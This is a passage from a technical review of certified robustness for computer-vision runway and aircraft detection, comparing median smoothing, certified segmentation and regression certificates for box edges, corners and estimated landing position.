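A majority vote works for labels but not for box coordinates, which rarely repeat exactly across noisy copies of a frame. The detector may place the left edge of the runway at pixel 300.2 in one copy and 300.9 in the next, so no value wins a majority. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) replaced the vote with the median of each coordinate. They describe the result as the first certified defence for object detectors. The method treats the detector as a black box and needs no retraining.

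The certificate also guarantees only that the box's edges stay within stated limits, not that the answer stays exactly the same.

### Why averaging the coordinates gives loose bounds

The obvious way to combine many numbers is to average them, and a guarantee for averages already existed. Suppose a coordinate always lies between *l* and *u*, and its average over the noisy copies is *m*. Let *q* be the position of *m* within the range, (*m* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). For any perturbation with a norm of at most ε, the new average lies between

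*l* + (*u* − *l*) Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) − ε/σ) and *l* + (*u* − *l*) Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) + ε/σ).

If the average left edge is at pixel 512 in a frame 1,024 pixels wide, with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the formula guarantees only that the average stays between pixels 77 and 947. Those limits are too wide to be useful for landing. The formula uses only the average and the possible range of positions, so the limits would be the same even if every noisy copy had put the edge at exactly 512. In a frame 2,448 pixels wide, the limits for a central edge would be 183 and 2,265.

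The bounds are tighter near the sides of the frame. In the 1,024-pixel frame, an average at pixel 50 can move only between pixels 1 and 424. Chiang and colleagues point out that objects in the middle of the image therefore get the weakest protection. On a straight approach, the runway is usually in the middle.

Averages are also sensitive to stray detections. If the detector puts an edge at pixel 100 in 95% of the copies and at pixel 900 in the other 5%, the average is 140, which matches none of its predictions, while the median is still 100.

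### How far the median can move

Let *h*_p(*x*) be the *p*-th percentile of a coordinate under noise, meaning the value that a share *p* of the noisy copies fall at or below. The median is *h*_0.5. (For outputs that jump between values, such as labels, Chiang and colleagues define an upper and a lower version of each percentile.) Their lemma states that for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 norm below ε,

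*h*_a(*x*) ≤ *h*_p(*x* + δ) ≤ *h*_b(*x*), where *a* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ε/σ) and *b* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + ε/σ).

For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so *a* and *b* are Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, ε/σ is 1.44, so *a* is 7.5% and *b* is 92.5%. If the 7.5th percentile of the left edge is pixel 298 and the 92.5th is pixel 303, no perturbation smaller than 0.36 can move the median outside that range.

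The lemma follows from the two-class theorem for classifiers. The two classes are whether or not the left edge is at or below pixel 303. The base detector places the edge at or below 303 on 92.5% of the noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of 0.36. Inside that radius, it still does so on most noisy copies, so the median is still at or below 303. The same argument with the 7.5th percentile gives the lower limit. The argument does not depend on the width of the frame or on how far away the stray detections lie.

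The limits now depend on how much the coordinate jitters under noise. If the jitter is Gaussian with a standard deviation of *s* pixels, the median can move by at most 1.44*s* in either direction. The procedure has to estimate the percentiles from a finite number of copies, so it sorts the values and picks slightly more extreme ones. With the settings of Chiang and colleagues, these are roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles.

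### Turning a list of boxes into a fixed set of numbers

The lemma covers a function that returns one number, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy copy of the image to the next. Many output units in the detector each propose a box with an objectness score, which measures confidence that the box contains an object. Non-maximum suppression then discards low-scoring boxes, keeps the highest-scoring box, removes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats. A little noise can reorder the scores or add a box. The third box in one list may then mark a different object from the third box in the next, which would make percentiles for the third box meaningless.

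Chiang and colleagues align the lists of boxes from the noisy copies in three steps. They first divide the boxes into bins by label, location or both. The location bins are the cells of a 3 × 3 grid, and each box belongs to the cell that contains its centre. Next, they sort the boxes within each bin by objectness score or by the position of the centre. Finally, they pad each bin to a fixed length by filling the empty slots with infinity. Each coordinate of a slot then has a single value, possibly infinite, in every noisy copy.

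Binning limits the effect of an unstable detection. If the detector finds a dog in only some of the noisy copies of the image, the dog changes the order of the boxes in its own bin but not in the bin for cars.

The padding also determines whether the certificate covers the presence of an object. If a slot is empty in more than 7.5% of the copies, its 92.5th percentile is infinity, and the certificate cannot rule out that an attack would make the box disappear. If the slot is filled in fewer than 7.5% of the copies, the 7.5th percentile is infinity too, and the slot is certain to stay empty. Between these two levels, the smoothed detector still reports a box if more than half of the copies contain one, but without a guarantee. Allowing for sampling error tightens these thresholds to about 5%.

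The label is a fifth coordinate, stored as a number. It counts as certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal. When each bin holds a single label, these bounds are always equal for a box whose presence is certified.

### The worst overlap among 16 boxes

Chiang and colleagues call a box certifiably correct if its IoU with the true box stays above a threshold, usually 0.5, wherever its edges lie within the bounds on its four coordinates. If the bounds allow the left edge to reach or pass the right edge, or the top to reach or pass the bottom, the worst IoU is zero. Otherwise, the worst IoU can be found by checking the 16 boxes that put each coordinate at its lower or upper bound. Moving one edge away from its true position, with the others fixed, can only reduce the IoU, so the worst IoU always occurs with each edge at an end of its range.

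Suppose the smoothed detector places a 60 × 30 pixel runway box perfectly and each coordinate has a bound of 4 pixels either way. The worst of the 16 boxes has all four edges moved inwards. It measures 52 × 22 pixels and has an IoU of 0.64, which passes. With the same bounds, the top and bottom edges of a 12 × 8 pixel aircraft box can meet, so the worst IoU is zero.

| True box | Worst IoU at ±1 pixel | At ±2 pixels | At ±4 pixels |
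|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, 60 × 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Runway, 25 × 25 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Aircraft, 12 × 8 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0 |

An IoU of 0.5 allows bounds up to 5.7 pixels wide for the larger runway but only 1.4 pixels wide for the aircraft. If the jitter is Gaussian and ε = 0.36, its standard deviation at the box edges can be about 4 pixels for the runway and slightly less than 1 pixel for the aircraft. Any error in the median box itself reduces these limits.

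The calculation is pessimistic because it combines the worst cases for all four edges. Each bound is valid by itself, but a perturbation that moves the left edge as far as possible may not also move the other three as far as possible.

### Results on COCO

The main experiment used all 5,000 test images of COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with many kinds of objects. The base detector was YOLOv3, an older model, trained on clean images. For each image, a denoiser processed 2,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.25 before they reached the detector. The certificates covered perturbations smaller than 0.36 and required an IoU of 0.5.

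YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.66% without smoothing. With smoothing, it scored about 32% on clean images, and its certified average precision was about 4.2%. A better base detector doesn't guarantee a better smoothed one, since Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN both scored lower than YOLOv3 after smoothing despite slightly higher scores without it. Mask R-CNN went from 51.28% to 30.53%, with 1.67% certified, and Faster R-CNN went from 50.47% to 29.89%, with 1.54% certified.

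In the simplest version, which sorted boxes by location without binning them, the smoothed YOLOv3 scored 21.51% on clean images and had a certified score of 1.24%. Binning by label raised these figures to 29.75% and 3.32%, and binning by both label and location raised them to 32.04% and 4.18%. Much of the loss in the simplest version therefore came from comparing the wrong boxes.

Certified average precision combines certified recall and certified precision. Certified recall is the share of true objects with a certifiably correct box. Certified precision is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the largest number of boxes that the smoothed detector could report under attack. At an objectness threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector found 20.87% of the objects and could certify 11.44%, so more than half of the objects it found had a certificate. Precision fell much more, from 91.93%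 to 29.73%, because every slot filled in more than a small share of the noisy copies counts as a possible false detection, even if it is usually empty.

Chiang and colleagues also varied the radius on the first 500 images, at the same objectness threshold. The percentiles in this table are calculated for σ = 0.25.

| Radius ε | Percentiles that bound the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
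|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 63.13% | 13.46% |
| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 41.39% | 10.79% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 28.86% | 9.10% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 15.82% | 6.78% |

Without an attack, precision was 89.30% and recall was 16.07%. When the radius increased from 0.10 to 0.50, certified recall halved, but certified precision fell by three quarters. At the larger radius, a slot counts as a possible false detection even if only 2.3% of the copies fill it.

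To see how loose the bound is, the team attacked the smoothed detector with DAG, a method that searches for a perturbation that makes a detector mislabel its boxes. The attack reduced recall by only 1.1%, far less than the certificates allow. The bound is therefore probably loose, but the test can't prove that the detector is robust. The attack took 20 steps and estimated each step's direction from only five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might do more damage. The true worst case lies between the damage this attack did and the damage the certificate permits.

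These figures are weak evidence of how well a smoothed runway detector would do. COCO scenes contain many objects of many classes, and even the unsmoothed YOLOv3 scored below 50% on them, whereas the YOLOv8 runway detector tested on LARD 2.0 scored about twice as high. The certificate for a runway would depend on how often the detector finds the runway under noise and how much the edges of the predicted box move, and nobody appears to have published either number.

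### A scene with one runway

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses a version of LARD with exactly one annotated runway per image. For these images, the base function can return only the highest-scoring box, or infinity if there is none. With a single slot and a single label, sorting and binning are unnecessary, and no other detection can push the runway into a different slot. The smoothed detector also reports at most one box per image, which removes most of the loss in certified precision seen on COCO.

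A runway can be certified only if the detector finds it in at least 92.5% of the noisy copies, or about 95% after allowing for sampling error, and the four edges of its box vary little enough to keep the worst-case IoU above the threshold. A motorway that outscores the runway in 10% of the copies would prevent certification, because at least some of the outer percentiles would then come from the motorway's box.

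Parallel runways cause the same problem more often. If the left runway has the highest score in 60% of the copies and the right one in 40%, the median box is on the left runway, but the bounds stretch across both. With three runways, the median box can even be one that the base detector did not predict in any copy. Each coordinate's median is a value the detector produced, but the four medians are separate and can come from different runways.

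Bougacha and colleagues include airports with several runways in LARD 2.0, so a practical system would have to handle them. One option is to keep only boxes near the position that navigation data predicts for the assigned runway. This rule preserves the guarantee, as does a crop taken from the same data. It works only if the navigation error is smaller than the gap between the runways in the image.

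### Several small aircraft

When a frame can contain several aircraft, the assignment of detections to slots again affects the certificates. Suppose two aircraft fall in the same bin, and the detector finds the first-sorted one in 85% of the copies and the other in 99%. Whenever the detector misses the first aircraft, the second moves into its slot. If the misses are independent, the second slot is empty in about 16% of the copies, so its upper bound is infinite. The first slot holds the second aircraft in about 15% of the copies, so its bounds range from one aircraft's coordinates to the other's. Neither aircraft gets a useful certificate, although the detector almost always finds the second one. A false detection that sorts ahead of an aircraft has the same effect if it appears in more than 7.5% of the copies.

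Smaller cells would make such collisions rarer but would add more boundaries. In a 2448 × 2048 frame, each cell of a 3 × 3 grid measures about 816 × 683 pixels. If an aircraft's centre lies on a boundary, jitter of a single pixel can place it in one cell in half of the copies and in the neighbouring cell in the rest. Neither cell can then certify the aircraft, even if the detector finds it in every copy. Overlapping cells would help, because at least one would contain the aircraft well inside its boundary, but the system would then need a fixed rule for merging duplicate certified boxes.

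For collision avoidance, missing an aircraft is usually worse than a false alarm, and the lemma allows a detector to reflect this. The detector can have a separate yes-or-no output for each cell and report an aircraft when it finds one there in at least 20% of the noisy copies, instead of half. At ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the report is then certain to survive an attack if the detector finds the aircraft in at least 72.5% of the copies, compared with 92.5% under the majority rule. However, an empty cell is certain to stay empty only if at most 1.1% of the copies produce a false detection, instead of 7.5%.

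The contrast limit described earlier applies whichever rule is used. For the 6 × 6 pixel aircraft in that example, a system cannot certify both the aircraft and the empty sky at 0.36.

### Certifying pixels instead of boxes

Segmentation can also locate a runway. A segmentation network gives every pixel a class, such as runway or background, so smoothing can use majority votes again and doesn't have to match boxes between noisy copies. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do this for large images.

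Certifying each pixel separately and taking the smallest radius fails, because one unstable pixel would leave the whole image without a certificate. Fischer and colleagues therefore set a threshold τ and abstain on any pixel whose leading class gets a share of the vote no greater than τ. All the other pixels get the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 when τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The procedure uses the same noisy copies of the image for every pixel.

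The second difficulty is the number of statistical tests. A 1024 × 2048 frame has about 2.1 million pixels, and with a failure probability of 0.1% each, around 2,000 could receive a false certificate. Dividing the failure probability equally among the pixels is safe but causes many abstentions. Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which ranks the pixels by strength of evidence and applies the strictest test only to the first. This keeps the chance of even one false certificate in the image below the chosen level.

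Their theorem states that the output for a certified pixel stays the same under attack. The proof supports a slightly weaker guarantee, that the leading class stays the same. That class's vote share can still fall below τ, so an attacker may be able to make the method abstain on a pixel it had certified, as with smoothed classifiers.

The main test used 100 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The images are 1024 × 2048 pixels, which is close to the frame sizes of aircraft cameras. Mean IoU in this table is the overlap between predicted and true pixels, averaged over the classes.

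| Size at which the network ran | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Pixels without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% |
| Full | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% |
| Half width and height | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% |
| Quarter width and height | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% |

An ordinary network without certificates reached 97% accuracy and a mean IoU of 0.81 at full size. The second and third rows support the earlier argument about averaging pixels. At the same noise level, halving the image's width and height raised accuracy from 34% to 86%, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to the denoising effect of resizing. The same resizing would do more harm to a thin strip of runway at 6,000 metres.

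These results are not comparable to the 4.2% certified average precision on COCO at a similar radius, although they look far better. Roads, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene, so a network can label most pixels correctly while missing every small object. Mean IoU, which gives each class equal weight, is much lower.

Abstentions also tend to fall at boundaries, where a runway box needs precision. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) tested the method of Fischer and colleagues on 100 Cityscapes images. It abstained on 19.3% of the pixels at the boundaries between classes but on only 5.1% of the others.

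Anani and colleagues reduce abstentions by falling back on broader classes. If a pixel switches between "car" and "truck" under noise, their method tries to certify it as "vehicle". At a radius of 0.22, this reduced abstentions from 14% to 10% of pixels on Cityscapes, and from 28% to 18% on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes. A network that distinguishes only runway from background would gain nothing, because the only broader class would include every pixel. A network that also labels taxiways could certify a pixel that switches between runway and taxiway as paved surface, and a detector of other traffic could report an aircraft without certifying whether it is an aeroplane or a helicopter.

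A certified mask can be converted into bounds on a box. An attack cannot remove pixels certified as runway or add pixels certified as background, so the smallest possible box encloses just the certified runway pixels and the largest also encloses all the abstentions. If the abstentions form a band two pixels wide on either side of the true edge, a 60 × 30 runway has an inner box of 56 × 26 and an outer box of 64 × 34. The worst IoU with the 60 × 30 box is 0.81, the same as with bounds of 2 pixels on each coordinate.

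But a single abstained pixel in a far corner of the frame would stretch the outer box across the whole image. The conversion therefore needs a rule that ignores isolated pixels, and the bounds must hold for that rule too. A simple rule is to keep only the pixels inside a search window fixed in advance from navigation data.

Scores that leave out abstentions can hide uncertainty at an object's edges. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) reports a certified Dice score, a measure of overlap similar to IoU, that ignores the pixels on which the method abstains. For a runway, such a score could be nearly perfect even if the method abstained on every edge pixel.

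### Whether later work has beaten the 2020 results

No later work appears to report a higher certified average precision on COCO against ℓ2 perturbations. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, July 2026) reviews certified detectors and mentions median smoothing, but no later method that uses smoothing. It describes median smoothing as attractive because it certifies the boxes directly, but says it requires too much computation for detectors that must respond quickly.

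Certified segmentation has advanced more, though the gains depend on the baseline. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) put a diffusion model in front of the network to remove noise, and claim an average gain of 21 percentage points in accuracy. On Cityscapes at a radius of 0.34, they reached 65%, while Fischer and colleagues had reached 34% at full size and 86% at half size. At 0.17, the diffusion version was worse than the original, with 77% against 88%. On Pascal Context, a dataset of varied photographs, it beat the half-size version at 0.34, with 54% against 36%.

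Other researchers have certified detectors without smoothing them. Lébé and colleagues describe a 2025 runway detector by Nirala and Sarkar that is closer to a working system than the toy network in *VerifIoU*. It is a modified YOLOv2, trained and certified with interval bounds, which track the range of every value inside the network as the pixels vary. The certificates cover ℓ∞ perturbations, but only on LARD crops of 128 × 128 pixels.

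*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that make objects disappear. The method estimates the range of a YOLO network's outputs under random perturbations, then formally verifies the non-maximum suppression step within that range. It leaves the detector unchanged, so it avoids the drop in clean accuracy that smoothing causes. But because the range is estimated from random perturbations, an attacker could choose a rare perturbation that pushes the outputs outside it. Median smoothing's guarantee covers every perturbation within its radius, apart from the small failure probability.

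Small-norm certificates do not cover printed patches. *DetectorGuard* (2021) certifies that such a patch cannot hide an object. It reports clean performance close to that of ordinary detectors and criticises median smoothing for performing poorly on clean images.

Lébé and colleagues limit how fast a detector's internal features and class scores can change as the image changes. Their experiments also show that very small changes to an image can make an ordinary runway detector fail. On LARD frames of 1024 × 1024 pixels, a standard detector's mean average precision was 95.1% on clean images. Attacks with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 reduced it to 16.0% when they aimed to erase detections and to 1.6% when they targeted the box coordinates. Spread evenly over the image, a norm of 1.0 changes each colour value by 0.14 grey levels. The attacks could use fractions of a grey level, so an attacker restricted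 to 8-bit images might achieve less.

The constrained detector scored 94.8% on clean images, and 47.7% and 20.3% under the same two attacks, with one forward pass per frame. The part of the network that outputs box coordinates is unconstrained, so the detector has no certificate for the runway's location.

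## Certifying runway corners, position and other continuous outputs

A box locates the runway in the image, but to land, an aircraft needs its position relative to the runway. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, estimate this position from key points such as the runway's corners, as in the LARD 2.0 design. A solver searches for the camera position and attitude that best fit those points. Position and attitude have six unknowns. A box supplies only four numbers, too few to determine them, while four corners supply eight.

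### How a pixel error becomes a position error

In a simple camera model, an object of width *W* at distance *Z* spans *w* = *fW*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. In the earlier LARD 2.0 example, *f* is about 887 pixels, and the near edge of the 45-metre runway spans 13.3 pixels at 3,000 metres and 142.5 pixels at 280 metres.

The system can rearrange the formula to estimate the distance as *fW*/*w*. If one corner is one pixel too far out, the estimate at 3,000 metres drops to 2,790 metres. At 280 metres, the same error changes the estimate by only 2 metres. The error per pixel is roughly *Z*²/(*fW*), so it grows with the square of the distance *Z*.

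A full solver also uses the far corners, which help determine the aircraft's height. Valentin and colleagues warn that the solution becomes sensitive to small pixel errors at low altitudes. From a low angle, the runway's near and far edges almost coincide in the image. For a 3,000-metre runway seen from 3,000 metres before the threshold, they are 23 pixels apart on a 3-degree approach but only 8 pixels apart at 1 degree. In both cases, a one-pixel error in this gap changes the estimated height by about 7 metres, which is 4% of the true height at 3 degrees and 13% at 1 degree.

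A limit on the position error implies a pixel tolerance for each corner. Median smoothing can certify this tolerance one coordinate at a time, using its percentile lemma. Several newer methods use other approaches to certify regression models, which output numbers instead of classes.

### RS-Reg and α-smoothing

Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user define an accepted region for each output, such as all values within 5 pixels of a reference value. Here *p*_A is the probability that the output for one noisy copy lies in that region. The user also chooses a probability P. For every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most

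R = σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

the output for one noisy copy stays in the region with probability at least P. This is the argument for classifiers again, with "inside" and "outside" as the two classes. At P = 50%, the radius is the same as for a two-class classifier. The only quantity to estimate is a lower bound on *p*_A, which comes from counting how many noisy copies give an accepted output.

This certificate covers a single noisy run. RS-Reg also certifies the average of many runs, but one extreme output can move the average out of the region, so the method assumes that the outputs have known limits. If those limits are loose, averaging can give a smaller radius than a single run.

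In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) use trimming to remove the need for limits on the outputs. For each output, the method sorts the values from *n* noisy copies, discards a share α from each end (this α is not the failure probability) and averages the rest. Without trimming, the result is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

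Suppose the method averages 50 outputs after discarding the highest 20% and the lowest 20%, which is ten values from each end. If no more than ten outputs lie outside the accepted region, trimming removes them all, even if they are all on the same side, so the average of the remaining values lies inside. The chance of success is therefore at least the binomial probability of having ten or fewer bad outputs. If each output is acceptable with probability 90%, this lower bound is 99%. It drops to 94% with 15% trimmed from each end, and to 0.5% with no trimming.

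The radius formula is the same as before, except that it replaces P with the per-copy success rate at which the trimmed average succeeds with probability P. The certificate bounds the probability that the trimmed average leaves a region around *f*(*x*), the base model's output on the clean image. RS-Reg's definition uses a region around a reference value *y* that comes with each example.

P applies to each output separately. If P is 90% for each of eight corner coordinates, the eight could all be in their regions as little as 20% of the time.

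Of the published tests, the α-smoothing experiments come closest to estimating an aircraft's position. They use Cambridge Landmarks, a dataset of outdoor photographs, and DSAC*, a system that estimates where the camera was. The images measure 480 × 854 pixels. The last column of this table is calculated from the settings.

| Scene | Images | Accepted error | σ | P | Upper limit on any radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
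| Great Court | 760 | 5 m | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| King's College | 343 | 1 m | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| St. Mary Church | 530 | 5 m | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

The team estimated *p*_A from 100 noisy copies at 75% confidence, so even if all the copies agree, the lower bound is only about 0.986 and the radius is below 2.2σ. A radius of 0.11, spread evenly over one of these images, corresponds to changing each value by 0.025 grey levels.

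The trimmed average, with α = 0.35 and ten copies, had a lower certified median error than the base model in all three scenes and at every perturbation size tested. In Great Court, it roughly matched the earlier RS-Reg result, which had needed a 200% "discount" (a wider accepted region for the smoothed output). Images with difficult lighting, poor perspective or obstructions received little or no certificate.

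The certified error can understate the effect of an attack. It adds a fixed 150 centimetres to the position error when the perturbation exceeds the certified radius, but an attack on an image without a certificate might move the estimated position much further. A landing system would also need much stronger guarantees than 75% confidence and a P of 0.8 or 0.9.

### Certificates from variance and gradient

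In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) smooth a model by taking its mean output under noise, *g*(*x*). *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses the same definition for predicted paths. Zhang and Frank bound the difference between *g*(*x* + δ) and *g*(*x*), so their reference value is the smoothed model's own output.

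Their simplest certificate needs only the variance of the base model's output under noise, *s*². When the noise centre moves by δ, some noisy images become more likely and others less likely. The change in the mean is the average of the output's deviation from *g*(*x*) multiplied by the relative change in likelihood. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, shows that the change is at most *s*√(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1). Setting this equal to a tolerance T gives

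R = σ√ln(1 + T²/*s*²).

The next certificate adds the gradient of the smoothed output. Its length, G, tells how far the mean output moves per unit of a very small perturbation in the most sensitive direction. The largest possible shift at radius R is then

√(*s*² − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG,

and a numerical search finds the R at which this reaches T. The quantity σ²G² can never exceed *s*². It equals *s*² only if the output is a linear function of the pixels, so σ²G²/*s*² is the share of the variance that a linear trend explains. If the output also has known limits, a third version uses them together with the mean and gives the tightest bounds, again by numerical search.

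Zhang and Frank tested the versions with known limits on two tasks, with 100 images each. The first is estimating the rotation of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits from MNIST, and the second is estimating age from UTKFace photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives the mean certified radius at each method's best noise level.

| Task | Tolerance | With gradient | Without gradient | α-smoothing |
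|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rotation | 10 degrees | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.120 |
| Age | 6 years | 2.152 | 1.651 | 0.817 |

α-smoothing gave a radius of zero on 6 of the digits and 59 of the faces. On the digits, it certified nothing at σ = 0.5 or above, while the gradient method did best at σ = 0.75. The gradient method was also accurate there. For 95 of the 100 digits, it was within 10 degrees of the true angle and had a certified radius of at least 0.15, compared with 39 for α-smoothing. At a radius of 0.25, its own figure fell to 5.

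Both methods used a "success probability" of 0.9, but for α-smoothing this is the required chance that the output lies in the accepted region, while for the gradient method it is the confidence that the certificate is true. The main experiments also leave out median smoothing with percentile bounds, which would be the most relevant comparison for a runway corner.

The statistical guarantee is weaker than for classifiers. Zhang and Frank estimate the variance and gradient from a finite sample, but their confidence intervals are exact only for an infinite one, so they acknowledge that the certificate has no strict finite-sample guarantee. When they searched for attacks on the digits at σ = 0.5, they found perturbations smaller than the certified radius that broke the tolerance on 2 of 100 images, one of them only 39% of that radius. Their intervals allow a 5% failure rate, which covers these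 two failures but is much higher than the 0.1% common for classifiers. Where the search found an attack within its limit, the smallest one was on average 3.4 times the certified radius, so most of the certificates are conservative.

### Whether the certificate covers the output in use

Zhang and Frank object that RS-Reg and α-smoothing certify that the smoothed output stays close to the wrong value, the base model's output, when the system in use reports the smoothed output. They argue that centring the accepted region on the smoothed output instead breaks the proof, because that centre is itself a random estimate.

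The objection matters even more in flight, where the system receives one frame that may already contain an attack. The system has no access to the true corner position, and the attacker may have changed the base detector's output on that frame.

However, the random centre seems to have a simple remedy, which is to compute the centre from one batch of noisy copies and estimate *p*_A from a fresh batch. The centre is then fixed before the second batch begins, and the RS-Reg theorem holds for any fixed reference value. Cohen and colleagues likewise use separate samples to guess a class and then certify it.

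Median smoothing doesn't have this problem. Its lemma bounds the median for *x* + δ by percentiles for *x*, without using the true value or the base output *f*(*x*). Chiang and colleagues use true boxes only to score their results. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) also defines the smoothed regression model as the median under noise, so the certified output is the one the system reports.

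The median certificate also works on a frame that an attacker has already altered. If the perturbation is smaller than the radius, the original frame lies within that radius of the received one, so the original's median lies between the percentiles computed from the received frame.

### One corner, five radii

Suppose a corner's horizontal coordinate has a tolerance of 5 pixels, and its standard deviation under noise at σ = 0.25 is 2 pixels. The variance formula gives R = 0.25 × √ln(1 + 25/4) ≈ 0.35. If the output is Gaussian, the percentile lemma limits the median's shift to 2R/σ pixels, which reaches 5 pixels at R = 0.625.

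The next table adds the other methods and assumes Gaussian output with no sampling error. For RS-Reg and α-smoothing, it also assumes that the accepted region is centred on the mean output.

| Method | What the certificate limits | Reference value | What to estimate | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | shift of the median | smoothed output | two percentiles | 0.625 |
| RS-Reg, one noisy run, P = 0.9 | chance of leaving the region | label or base output | share of copies inside | 0.24 |
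| α-smoothing, 100 copies, α = 0.49, P = 0.9 | chance of leaving the region | base output | share of copies inside | 0.52 |
| Zhang and Frank, variance only | shift of the mean | smoothed output | variance | 0.35 |
| Zhang and Frank, with gradient | shift of the mean | smoothed output | variance and gradient length | 0.35 to 0.625 |

The percentile radius is larger mainly because it uses more information. A variance of 4 is compatible with many distributions, including ones in which a few noisy copies give very large errors. An attack can make those rare errors common, so the variance formula gives a smaller radius to allow for them. The percentile radius uses the percentiles of a Gaussian, which rule out those distributions.

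If only the output's variance were known, the median could be certified only up to R = 0.18, about half the radius for the mean, so the median isn't inherently better. In the worst case, half of the copies give one value, 24% give a value 5 pixels higher and the rest lie in between. At any larger radius, the median could then move by more than 5 pixels.

In practice, though, a system can measure the percentiles, which helps most when the detector occasionally picks the wrong object. Suppose the corner behaves as before in 99% of the copies but jumps 300 pixels to the right in the other 1%. The standard deviation rises from 2 to about 30 pixels, and the variance-only radius falls from 0.35 to 0.04, while the percentile radius falls only to 0.54.

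Adding the gradient closes the gap only if the corner's position is almost perfectly linear in the pixel values. In the original example, the radius is 0.40 when a linear trend explains 90% of the variance, 0.48 at 99% and 0.625 at 100%. At 32%, the radius is 0.35, the same as with the variance alone.

The gradient is also harder to estimate in a large frame. Zhang and Frank use only its length, because estimating every component would take far too many samples. But the estimate of the length multiplies the outputs and noise of different copies, and its error grows with √*d*. By a standard calculation, 10,000 copies give an error in σ²G² of about 0.4% of the output variance for an MNIST digit and 25% for a 1024 × 1024 colour frame. The larger error is too big to distinguish a nearly linear corner from one where the gradient does not help. The error of a percentile estimate does not depend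 on *d*, so percentiles are the better choice for runway corners.

### Certifying the corners first

One way to certify a position is to certify all eight corner coordinates at the same radius and then find every position the solver could return for corners within the certified bounds. As with tiles, each of the eight certificates needs a stricter failure probability.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, work backwards from the permitted error in position and attitude. They analyse how strongly each key point affects the solver and assign each point the largest pixel tolerance they can. Their example is a parked aeroplane with 23 key points. They then use formal verification, not smoothing, to check the tolerances over blends of chosen images, such as a scene at different brightness levels. The same tolerances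 could be targets for smoothing, because they depend only on the geometry.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, bound the aircraft's position relative to the runway using a limit on how much the aircraft's state can change per pixel. Multiplying this limit by a pixel error gives a bound on the position error. A single limit for the whole approach would be very loose, because a one-pixel error in the width of the runway's near edge changes the estimated distance by about 225 metres at 3,000 metres but by 2 metres at 280 metres. A separate limit for each stage of the approach would be much tighter. Their full method works on black-and-white images and assumes that no other object looks like a runway or touches the pixels around it. An attacker could violate this assumption.

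Certifying the corners separately also ignores any correlation between their errors. For the 45-metre runway at 280 metres, suppose Gaussian noise jitters each of the two near corners by 2 pixels. At R = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, each corner can then move by up to 2.9 pixels. If both move outwards or both move inwards, the width changes by 5.8 pixels, so the estimated distance can be anywhere from 269 to 292 metres. Separate corner bounds give this same range even if noise usually moves both corners in the same direction, which hardly changes the width.

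### Smoothing the pipeline with the solver included

The percentile lemma holds for any base function, so the base function can include the solver. Each noisy copy goes through the corner network and the solver, and the system takes percentiles of the resulting distances, heights and sideways offsets. The certificate is in metres and needs no separate analysis of the solver.

In the example at 280 metres, the certified distance range shrinks to 272 to 288 metres if the two corners jitter independently, and to almost nothing if they always move together. It stays as wide as the range from separate corner bounds only if the corners always move in opposite directions. At 3,000 metres, the same jitter gives a range of about 2,300 to 4,300 metres even for independent corners, which is too wide to be useful for guidance. To narrow it enough, the detector would have to place distant corners far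 more precisely under noise.

The solver may fail on some copies or return an absurd position. The system can count these results as infinite, as median smoothing does with missing boxes, and the bounds remain finite if such results are rare enough. The base function can also include the runtime check that Valentin and colleagues use to reject corners that don't fit the runway's known shape. As with cropping, the solver's starting point should come from navigation data, not from the previous frame.

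Separate medians have the same drawback here as for boxes, because the median distance, height and angles may together form a pose that the solver never returned.

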